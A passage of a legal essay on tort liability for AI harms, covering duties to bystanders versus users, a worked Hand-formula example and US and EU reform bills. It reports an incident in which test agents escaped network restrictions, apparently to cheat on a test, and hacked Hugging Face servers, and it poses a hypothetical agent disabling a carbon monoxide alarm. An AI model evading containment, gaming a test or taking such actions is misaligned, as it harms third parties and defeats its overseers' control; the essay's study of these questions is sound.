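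Jurors could infer carelessness from the falling barrel because they knew from experience that barrels seldom fall from warehouses unless someone has been careless. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents. If even careful developers sometimes produce agents that commit fraud, the fraud is weaker evidence of carelessness, and juries that always inferred carelessness from it would in effect be imposing strict liability. But the developer has the test results and monitoring records, so it is much better placed than the victim to show that it was careful.

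### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had weakened several models' usual safeguards to test how well they could exploit software flaws. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. According to OpenAI, a main cause was that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding answers online. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also entered systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, an AI cloud company, and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

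The evidence of careless supervision is fairly strong. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests. The investigation's leaders did not know how significant the earlier messages were. The agents began using Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

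Agents had been evading OpenAI's restrictions for weeks, although OpenAI could say that the particular sequence of events was new. It could also argue that such tests show which safeguards a model needs before release. That is a good reason to run them, but not to resume them before finding out how the agents had reached the internet.

Hugging Face could have more trouble recovering for the kind of harm it suffered. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters someone's database without damaging it, but forces the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat and improving security. Existing tort law offers the owner no remedy, so he suggests that courts create a new duty based on the federal computer crime statute. If Hugging Face's losses were mainly of this kind, it would need a duty like that one to recover them.

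Other parties have sued instead. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a case that Lotz (2026) called a landmark in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and wants a court to stop them hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

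LASST relies on California's computer crime law and on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this section bars the defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". A defendant can still contest foreseeability or causation. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which a negligence claimant would not have to prove.

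California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Farrell reports in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (2026) that Bonta likened the company's conduct to a public nuisance and wants financial penalties and changes to its practices. His office argues in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. The state wants OpenAI to contain its agents, much as some old cattle laws required owners to fence in their animals. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the state had singled the company out for problems that other major AI companies share.

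Iowa's suit of 14 October includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Unlike a negligence claimant, a state enforcing a statute can often act before anyone is hurt.

Bernard and Hendrix also report that the state lawsuits cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face. This supports Ramakrishnan's warning that liability may discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, since a detailed report gives claimants evidence. American courts generally don't let claimants use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but many do admit a company's investigation of an accident as evidence. OpenAI published its report anyway, but Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI admitted its part, so OpenAI might not have been able to hide its role for long. A company whose agents did harm that nobody else noticed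 would have more reason to keep quiet.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for harm or disclose it, or that don't use independent evaluators. He doubts this would be enough. Some accidents could cost more than a company is worth, and a company facing ruin might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check on developers before anyone is hurt.

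### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set compensation at $129 million and found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. That made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

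Autopilot was not a fully independent agent, since McGee was supposed to watch the road and was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. But the verdict shows that a company can be liable to bystanders even when its customer was more to blame. The victims claimed defective design and failure to warn, and neither claim required them to have dealt with Tesla.

Dividing fault among defendants can still hurt bystanders. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share of the damages, so if McGee couldn't pay his 67%, the victims would bear the loss. Bystanders harmed by an AI agent could face the same problem if a jury put most of the fault on a small business that had deployed it. Making each defendant liable for the full amount would help bystanders more than raising the standard of care.

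### *Starbuck v. Google*

AI output can also harm a bystander's reputation. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss his claim, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

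She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but held that ordinary defamation precedents were enough at this stage. She left the newer questions for later, including Starbuck's allegation that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model. He says he learned this from the chatbot itself, and she thought it too early to rule out that a chatbot could examine its own programming.

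Defamation already covers damage to reputation, so Starbuck doesn't need Ramakrishnan's new duty. But the victim's status does matter in defamation. A public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, while a private person can usually win by proving carelessness. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court justified the difference partly by reasoning that public figures have usually accepted the risk of public attention. If Starbuck counts as a public figure, he will have to show what someone at Google knew. It would help his case if more false statements appeared after a complaint had identified the earlier ones.

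### Do bystanders deserve more protection than customers?

A customer chooses an AI service, benefits from it and can stop using it, while a bystander has none of these advantages. The California Supreme Court made a similar argument in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), after a defective car crossed the road and hit another vehicle. It held that bystanders could sue under strict product liability. It wrote that, if anything, they "should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user", because buyers can at least look for defects and choose a reputable maker.

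Some rules of strict liability already distinguish between people in this way. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), an exploding shell injured an inspector inside a munitions factory. The House of Lords rejected her claim under *Rylands* because nothing had escaped from the premises. Under § 24 of the Third Restatement, people who come close to a dangerous animal or activity for some benefit cannot rely on strict liability. A zoo visitor clawed by a tiger through the bars must therefore prove negligence, but a neighbour injured when the tiger gets into his garden does not have to.

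One reply is that bystanders such as Hugging Face and its users also benefit if AI tests lead to better security, even though they never agreed to be part of the test. We can judge this reply using the legal scholar George Fletcher's 1972 argument that people have a right to compensation for harm from risks much greater than those they impose on others. Drivers endanger one another about equally, so it is fair for them to owe compensation only when they are negligent. If everyone used agents, the same rule might be fair for everyday accidents involving agents. But Hugging Face did not expose OpenAI to anything like the risk that OpenAI's tests created.

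Another reply is that customers often have little real choice. Emma Doe's school gave her the laptop on which she used Gemini, and many adults accept terms they haven't read. Customers may also be in more danger than strangers because they rely on the system's output. Justice Peters noted in *Rowland* that the same precaution often protects everyone.

Some bills would nevertheless favour people who are not users. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue instead that AI needs different rules for different uses and kinds of harm, though they accept that tort law has moved over centuries towards a single standard of care. A state could impose strict liability for internal tests of models capable of serious attacks and keep negligence for agents that book flights. That would protect bystanders where they face unusual risks, without creating a category of claimant whose limits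 lawyers would dispute.

For everyday agents, a bystander's lack of consent is a better reason to deny the company certain defences than to raise its standard of care. If the agent in Abungu's example also burned down the house next door, the company could not rely on a waiver or shared fault against the neighbour, just as OpenAI could not rely on them against Suzanne Adams.

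## One failure judged under three rules: a worked example

Grading an AI company's duty affects who can sue, and it can also decide whether the company was careless at all. Courts judge carelessness partly by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so if the harm to some people doesn't count, the precaution is harder to justify.

### The barge and the formula

The best-known statement of this comparison is in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted her lines carelessly, and all six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*, and she sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but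 nobody knew she was leaking, because her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He wrote that an owner's duty to guard against injuries from a drifting barge depends on the probability that it will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. A storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely or more damaging, so the owner must then do more to prevent one.

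Hand applied the formula cautiously. He thought there could be no general rule about absent attendants, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and he left open whether custom might allow an attendant to be away at night. He held only that this barge needed someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse. The ruling did not require the owner to pay anyone, but it limited the owner's recovery to two-thirds of its loss from the sinking.

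Under section 3 of the Third Restatement, as quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, a person who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances" is negligent. The primary factors in deciding this are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions.

Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, cites studies finding that American courts rarely apply the formula explicitly and that most states' standard jury instructions omit it. He replies that courts often make some comparison of burden and risk anyway, and the example below requires only that.

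### A dangerous answer about medicine

The company and figures in this example are invented. The company runs a chatbot and lets other businesses build services on the same model. It learns from complaints that the model sometimes recommends a dangerous combination of medicines. Retraining and retesting the model would cost $2.0 million and prevent an expected 34 injuries, each of which would cost an average of $100,000. The bystanders include children whose parents follow the model's advice when giving them medicine.

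| Who would be hurt | Injuries prevented | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 12 | $1.2m |
| Free users | 7 | $0.7m |
| Downstream users | 6 | $0.6m |
| Adversarial users | 3 | $0.3m |
| Bystanders | 6 | $0.6m |
| Total | 34 | $3.4m |

The company decides against the fix, and a subscriber who follows the advice is injured. Suppose that, in deciding whether the company was careless, the court counts only harm to people to whom the company owes full reasonable care, and ignores lesser duties such as a duty to warn. Suppose also that all the adversarial users are flagrant trespassers.

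| Rule | Harm that counts | Is omitting the $2.0m fix careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Full care only for subscribers and bystanders | $1.8m | No |
| Full care for free users too, as invitees | $2.5m | Yes |
| Single standard for everyone | $3.4m | Yes |
| Single standard, except for flagrant trespassers | $3.1m | Yes |

Under the first rule the subscriber loses, even though the company owed her full care. She would have won if all 34 expected injuries had been to subscribers, so her claim fails because of other people's status. The company saves $2.0 million, and its users and bystanders suffer $3.4 million of harm.

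The second rule is closer to what land law would probably require, because most free users of a commercial chatbot would be invitees. The two versions of the single standard lead to the same result here, because the fix is worth making even without counting the intruders.

### Whose harm do courts count?

It isn't settled whether courts leave out harm to people outside the duty when they decide how much care is required. Geistfeld (2011) argues in *The Principle of Misalignment* that they do. In his account, the duty determines which risks matter, and a court can then ask how much care those risks require. When a driver hits a pedestrian, for example, the grief of the pedestrian's family is foreseeable, but most of it falls outside the driver's duty and so does not increase the care the driver must take.

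This view fits *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a famous American negligence case retold in *What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan 2026). A railway attendant jostled a man jumping onto a moving train. The man dropped a package, which turned out to contain explosives, and the blast brought heavy scales down on Helen Palsgraf at the other end of the station. Cardozo rejected her claim, holding that a claimant must sue for "a wrong personal to her" and cannot rely on a breach of duty to somebody else. By the same logic, the injured subscriber could not rely on the danger to people to whom the company owed no duty.

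Porat, by contrast, believes that courts do consider all the foreseeable risks when they set the standard of care (quoted in Green and Gilead's 2024 reply to him, *Maligned Misalignments*). The Third Restatement's commentary gives him some support, since it compares the burden of precautions with "the overall level of the foreseeable risk created by the actor's conduct". But Porat is less sure about harm that the law does not compensate. He imagines a precaution that costs 7 and prevents harm of 10, half of it emotional harm for which nobody can recover. Failing to take the precaution is careless if a court counts all the harm, because 7 is less than 10, but not if it counts only the recoverable harm of 5. He writes that he is "not certain of the answer" under existing law.

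Taken literally, Cardozo's principle would defeat every claim in the example. Each claimant could rely only on the danger to people like herself, and even the subscribers' $1.2 million is less than the cost of the fix. Geistfeld's approach avoids this result by adding up the harm to everyone the company owes a duty. Ramakrishnan goes further. He thinks liability for careless injury usually rests on the defendant's responsibility for infringing the claimant's right not to be injured, and he denies that it rests on a breach of duty to her. If he is right, there is less reason to ignore the other people the company endangered.

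Porat's view may also be closer to what happens at a trial. Under the great majority of American jury instructions, according to Geistfeld, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors who hear that the same fault endangered free users and a pharmacy's customers are unlikely to ignore the risk to those people.

However, the subscriber's win might not lead the company to fix the model. If the company owes damages only to subscribers and bystanders, it can expect to pay $1.8 million, which is still less than the $2.0 million cost of the fix. A company that cared only about money would pay the damages and leave the fault in place. Porat warns of this combination, in which the standard of care reflects all the harm but the damages cover only part of it. So grading can prevent a worthwhile fix whichever scholar is right about the standard of care.

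Geistfeld would answer that a company may not choose to pay damages instead of taking care, and that punitive damages exist to deter this kind of calculation. Punitive damages might close the gap, but courts don't award them routinely. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court also held that a jury may not use them to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not parties to the case, though it may consider that harm when judging how reprehensible the conduct was.

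### Precautions that protect everyone and precautions aimed at one group

Retraining a model is a *shared precaution*. The company pays for it once, and it protects everyone the model's answers might hurt. Mending the shopkeeper's rotten stair is another. Grading works badly for shared precautions because it compares the whole cost with only part of the benefit.

Other precautions protect only one group. An age check protects children, a notice to customers protects customers, and suspending a dangerous account protects the people its owner might attack. We can then compare the cost with the benefit to that group alone. Suppose a warning to adversarial users would cost $0.4 million and prevent all $0.3 million of the harm to them. Even a single standard would not require that warning, so owing adversarial users reasonable care does not mean spending without limit on them.

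Suppose a user has repeatedly threatened a named neighbour. Reviewing and suspending his account would cost the company $300 in staff time, and losing the service would cost him $200. The suspension would remove a 1 in 2,000 chance of an injury costing $2 million, an expected harm of $1,000. That is more than the combined burden of $500, so reasonable care requires the suspension if the company owes the neighbour a duty to protect her. If it owes her no such duty, the expected harm to her does not count and the claim fails. The result does not depend on how many subscribers or free users the company has.

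The suspension might also do harm, for instance by cutting the user off from a chatbot that was directing him to a crisis line. Perry (2024) argues that courts and scholars have mostly overlooked the harms that precautions cause to victims or other people. If the suspension caused an expected $600 of such harm, the total burden would be $1,100, and the company should look for another way to protect the neighbour.

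The two kinds of precaution can also interact. Return to the dangerous medical advice, and suppose that the company can put a clear warning in its own app for $0.1 million. The warning halves the harm to subscribers and free users, but does nothing for the other groups. It is obviously worth having, since it prevents $0.95 million of harm. The fix would then save less, because the warning has already prevented some of the injuries:

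- If the company owes full care to subscribers, free users and bystanders, the remaining harm that counts is $1.55 million. It no longer has to make the $2.0 million fix.
- Under a single standard, $2.45 million remains, or $2.15 million without the flagrant trespassers. The company still has to make the fix.

A graded duty thus gives the company a reason to protect the people to whom it owes more care with cheap, targeted measures and leave the fault in the model for everyone else. Even the more generous version of the land rules has this problem, because it required the company to fix the fault only until the company added the warning.

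### Limits of the calculation

Real companies don't have figures this precise. Choi points to the lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure risk, which is acknowledged in the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Small errors can decide a case. Under the narrowest rule in the example, the answer changes if the company has underestimated the harm that counts by a little over 11%. Under the single standard, it changes only if the company has overestimated the harm by about 70%, though with different invented figures a small error could change that answer too.

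The cost of the fix also includes the value of any help that users lose. In his article on AI liability, Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the information to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. If the retrained model in our example also refused many sensible questions, and users lost help worth $1.5 million, the total burden would be $3.5 million. Omitting the fix would then not be careless under any of the rules.

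Damages awards are a poor measure of how much care a risk of death deserves, because courts in most American states award nothing for the pleasures of life that a dead person has lost. Geistfeld argues that the law puts preventing serious injury above paying for it afterwards. He cites a survey of 89 judges, most of whom demanded more care when conduct threatened serious bodily injury than when it threatened property, although the costs and benefits were otherwise identical. A jury might therefore require a fix that cost somewhat more than $3.4 million.

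Using damages awards as prices could also bring status back in another form. Awards include lost income, so an injured lawyer usually receives more than an injured cleaner. If subscribers earned more than free users, their injuries would count for more even under a single standard. Porat describes a driver who goes at the same speed through a rich neighbourhood and then a poor one. He could not find any decision suggesting that the driver owed the richer pedestrians more care. The worked example above avoids this problem by giving every group the same average cost per injury.

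If the fix had cost $4.0 million, the company could have left the fault in place under every rule, and the injured people would have borne the $3.4 million. Weil identifies this problem with Hand's formula in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*.

Insurance weakens an AI company's incentive to take care if the premium does not depend on how safe the model is. An insurer could restore the incentive by charging less for a safer model, but it would need a reliable way to measure the risk. Ramakrishnan points out that general-purpose models are hard to insure against misuse because people can misuse them in so many ways.

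Insolvency is a greater problem for rare disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk of disaster | Developer's own expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m |

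The last column follows from his figures, because the developer cannot lose more than the $5 billion it has. Moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula requires the comprehensive programme. But the basic programme is cheaper for the developer, at $60 million including its expected loss, compared with at least $200 million for the comprehensive one.

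Ramakrishnan argues that negligence still encourages such a developer to spend more on safety than strict liability would, because a careful developer may escape liability. On these figures, he is right if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer would then spend $50 million and owe no damages, which would cost it less than choosing the basic programme. If the jury required the comprehensive programme, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

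## How reform proposals divide claimants

A legislature can decide openly whose injuries an AI company must pay for, and by December 2026 several had received liability proposals. These proposals matter more because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But nobody has settled whether the developer or the user should pay (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), and most of the proposals concentrate on that question. Only a few protect some injured people more than others, and those few don't rank people in the order the land rules do.

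### Rhode Island's bill for non-users

Rhode Island Senator Victoria Gu introduced an AI liability bill, S0358, in February 2025, and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored the House version, H5224. Gu wanted to settle who is responsible when an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025).

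H5224, published as the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train, and to some versions of them. It would have made the developer strictly liable for an injury to a "non-user" on two conditions:

- the model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it;
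- neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an AI agent to cut her gas bill. A carbon monoxide alarm keeps shutting down the boiler, so the agent disables the alarm, and the gas poisons both the owner and a tenant in the flat above. A careful person would not have disabled the alarm, and the owner had no reason to expect the agent to do so. Under H5224, the tenant could recover from the developer, however carefully it had trained and tested the agent. The owner, as a user, would have to rely on existing law and would probably need to prove that the developer was careless or the product defective. A burglar in the kitchen could recover on the same terms as the tenant, because he would also be a non-user. The bill would therefore have given him more protection than the paying customer,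 whereas ALEC's model Trespasser Responsibility Act keeps trespassers the least protected group.

The term "strict liability" is slightly misleading here. The developer's own care would be irrelevant, but the model's conduct would have to be wrongful by human standards, and the developer would have a defence if the model had met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. This is closer to an employer's liability for a careless employee than to an owner's liability for a tiger. For wrongs that depend on a state of mind, such as fraud, the court would presume that the model had the same state of mind as a person who behaved that way. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems have no mental states.

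The sponsors' reason supports only part of this scheme. The restaurant owner wasn't careless, so the tenant can't sue her and needs a claim against the developer. But the owner also has nobody else to sue. A better reason for favouring the tenant comes from *Elmore*, where the California Supreme Court said that bystanders have no chance to choose a safer product.

H5224 also did not define "user". Jake Moffatt, who typed questions into Air Canada's chatbot, would presumably be one. A passenger in a driverless taxi is harder to classify, as is a patient whose doctor relies on a diagnostic model. Courts might have had to draw distinctions as fine as the one that made a meter reader an invitee.

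A committee recommended holding S0358 for further study on 18 March 2025, and the bill died that June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

### A successor that covers everyone

Carson and three colleagues tried again in February 2026 with H8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It covers "all injuries" that meet its conditions, so the restaurant owner would have the same claim as her tenant. It drops the size threshold and makes a developer liable only if the model's conduct did not result from negligence by the user or by a company that modified the model.

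H8052 would end the ranking of claimants, but it would leave some of them worse off than they are now. It makes the developer's defences absolute, so they would also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. If a developer skipped its usual tests and its model missed a tumour that a competent radiologist might also have missed, the patient could argue under ordinary negligence law that the tests would have revealed a fault the developer could have fixed. Under H8052 she would lose, because the model had done as well as a careful human.

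The last action that BillTrack50 (2026) records is a committee's recommendation on 26 March to hold the bill for further study.

### The argument over stricter liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is a leading advocate of stricter liability. According to Stanciuc, he fears that existing law could leave nobody liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

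In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow. A claimant has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and courts seldom consider whether the developer should have released the model at all. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, a developer can take every known precaution and still leave other people to bear the remaining risk. Strict liability would make the developer bear that risk, which would give it a reason to do more safety research or delay release.

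In the invented example of the chatbot with dangerous advice about medicines, negligence law did not require the company to spend $4.0 million on a fix. Under strict liability the company might still leave the fault in place, but it would pay for the $3.4 million of harm, and it might decide that giving such advice wasn't worth the cost. Weil recognises that damages cannot deter a disaster too large for the developer to pay for, so he also proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of a much larger one.

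TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, opposed H8052, arguing that strict liability "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures". This is not true in general, because a developer that prevents an injury doesn't have to pay for it. Ramakrishnan makes a better version of the objection, which is that a developer too poor to pay for a disaster may take more care if doing so would clear it of liability.

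TechNet's argument is stronger for published models. Under H8052, a developer could be liable for what a stranger's modified copy did, even though the developer had no control over that copy. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) had made a similar complaint about H5224, saying that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses it. Neither bill distinguishes between a developer that hosts its model and one that has given up control of it by publishing it.

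TechNet also objects that the bills treat software as if it had a mind, and that a general-purpose model has no human equivalent for a court to compare it with. The first objection is weak, because a court can compare an agent's behaviour with a person's without deciding whether the agent is conscious. The second is stronger for an assistant that runs a whole house than for one that does a single task, such as looking after a boiler, where most people know that a careful caretaker would leave the carbon monoxide alarm on.

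AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) opposes state liability rules of this kind because judges may lack technical expertise and companies would face dozens of different standards. It calls for Congress to set a uniform rule instead. But American companies already sell products nationwide under tort laws that differ from state to state. The greater difficulty for a single state is that federal law could displace its rule. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

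### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express promises about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for that kind of defect, even to claimants who had never dealt with them.

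This is close to a single standard. Subscribers, free users, downstream users and bystanders could all sue on the same grounds. People who bypass safeguards could sue too, since the defect rule covers products that are dangerous when misused in a foreseeable way.

Claims about warnings are an exception. A developer would not have to warn of a risk that was open and obvious to the user, but the court would presume that no risk was obvious to a user under 18. Oddly, a bystander's claim could fail because the danger was obvious to an adult user, even if the bystander never saw the product.

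The bill treats businesses inconsistently. It defines "person" to include companies, and its main sections refer to "harm to business or consumer". Yet the section on who may sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals or their representatives, and classes of individuals. Under that wording, Hugging Face could not bring its own claim.

Under the bill, individuals could recover for more kinds of harm than negligence law usually allows, including financial and reputational injury. It also covers a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Bexis (2025), writing for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, complains that it is unclear what such a distortion is or how anyone would prove it.

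The rules for sharing liability between developers and deployers favour deployers. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the deployer once the developer was before the court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could then try to recover the money from it.

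That protects the pharmacy's customer from a foreign developer that ignores her lawsuit. It helps her less if the model is sound but the pharmacy carelessly gave it an out-of-date table of doses. The developer has not been careless, and adding a table is probably not a "substantial modification", which must change the system's purpose, function or design in a way the developer did not authorise or expect. So she would have to rely on state negligence law, which the bill displaces only where the two conflict. Buick had to inspect its wheels even though it bought them from a reputable supplier, but the bill places no equivalent duty on deployers.

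Developers and deployers also could not use their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. To challenge such terms, users would therefore not have to rely on the *Tunkl* factors or persuade a court that a chatbot is a necessity.

At the end of August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

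### Bills about AI agents

Two later bills focus on AI agents. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy want to make the developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Stanciuc adds that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. Liability would still depend on the company's care, with no ranking of victims.

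Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. It would make developers liable for harm caused by their AI agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the people the draft would help as third parties. If the final bill protected only third parties in this way, Congress would be considering the same reversed ranking, with bystanders above customers and other users, that Rhode Island's legislators dropped after a year.

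### Blaming the machine or the user

California's Assembly Bill 316 already stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy. LASST invokes this rule over the Hugging Face incident. The rule helps every claimant equally, but it creates no new duty of care, and a defendant may still argue that someone else was partly to blame.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, proposed a similar rule in a model bill in July 2026. The bill would treat the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses.

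In *Whodunit?*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, Pearson proposes shielding AI users from negligence claims. They would remain liable for torts and crimes they committed intentionally or recklessly. He imagines an elderly blogger whose AI tool invents a scandalous story, which the blogger publishes without realising that it is false and which goes viral. Pearson argues that AI is too complex and unpredictable for ordinary users to anticipate such errors. He expects the shield to encourage people to use AI, and to push companies to detect and filter out careless uses.

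This proposal divides defendants rather than claimants, but it could leave a bystander with nobody to sue. If the blogger was careless and the developer was not, the person in the story would have no negligence claim against either. Combining the shield with H8052 would be worse for someone with a physical injury, because the user's negligence would prevent strict liability for the developer and the shield would protect the user. Many users can't judge how reliable a model is, as Pearson says, but courts applying ordinary negligence law can take that into account when they decide what a reasonable user would have done. The blogger could have checked the story more easily than anyone else.

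### A duty to minors

In *It's Time for Accountability*, published on 30 November 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed varying the duty of care by age. The group urges Congress to require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Companies would also have to test their chatbots for risks to minors and publish the results. The group cites a survey in which 86% of children aged 9 to 17 used or interacted with AI.

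This duty resembles the exception for trespassing children, but the claimant would not have to show that the child was trespassing or failed to see the danger. A ten-year-old who had lied about her age would have the same protection as a pupil whose school gave her the chatbot. The duty would also apply before anyone was hurt, and whether or not the company knew that a particular user was a child. Some of the duties in California's SB 243 do depend on that knowledge.

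The weakness is that adults such as Zane Shamblin, who was 23, would receive no corresponding protection. Tests designed for children would help adults too if companies ran one model for everyone, but companies have begun to give the two groups separate versions. The article reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October. A company could improve its teen version and leave the adult one unchanged. Congress could state that ordinary negligence law still applies to adults, to avoid implying that companies owe them less.

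The proposal is also limited because a right to sue is worth little against a company with no money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The group says its technology will probably survive under licence. Testing before release would at least protect children whom damages could not compensate.

### Europe's protection for any injured person

The European Union has gone furthest towards strict liability without ranking claimants. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that day. Under Article 5, "any natural person" who suffers damage from a defective product is entitled to compensation. The injured person need not have bought or used the product, so Suzanne Adams's relationship to ChatGPT would not matter.

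The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on a company's servers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore help it much less in Europe than in San Francisco. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court may presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence. A company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

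The protection covers a broad range of claimants but a narrower range of losses. People can claim for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but not for property or data used only for professional purposes. Hugging Face would get nothing because it is a company, and Jake Moffatt would get nothing for the lost discount. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. A developer would rely heavily on that defence if nobody had foreseen how its model would behave.

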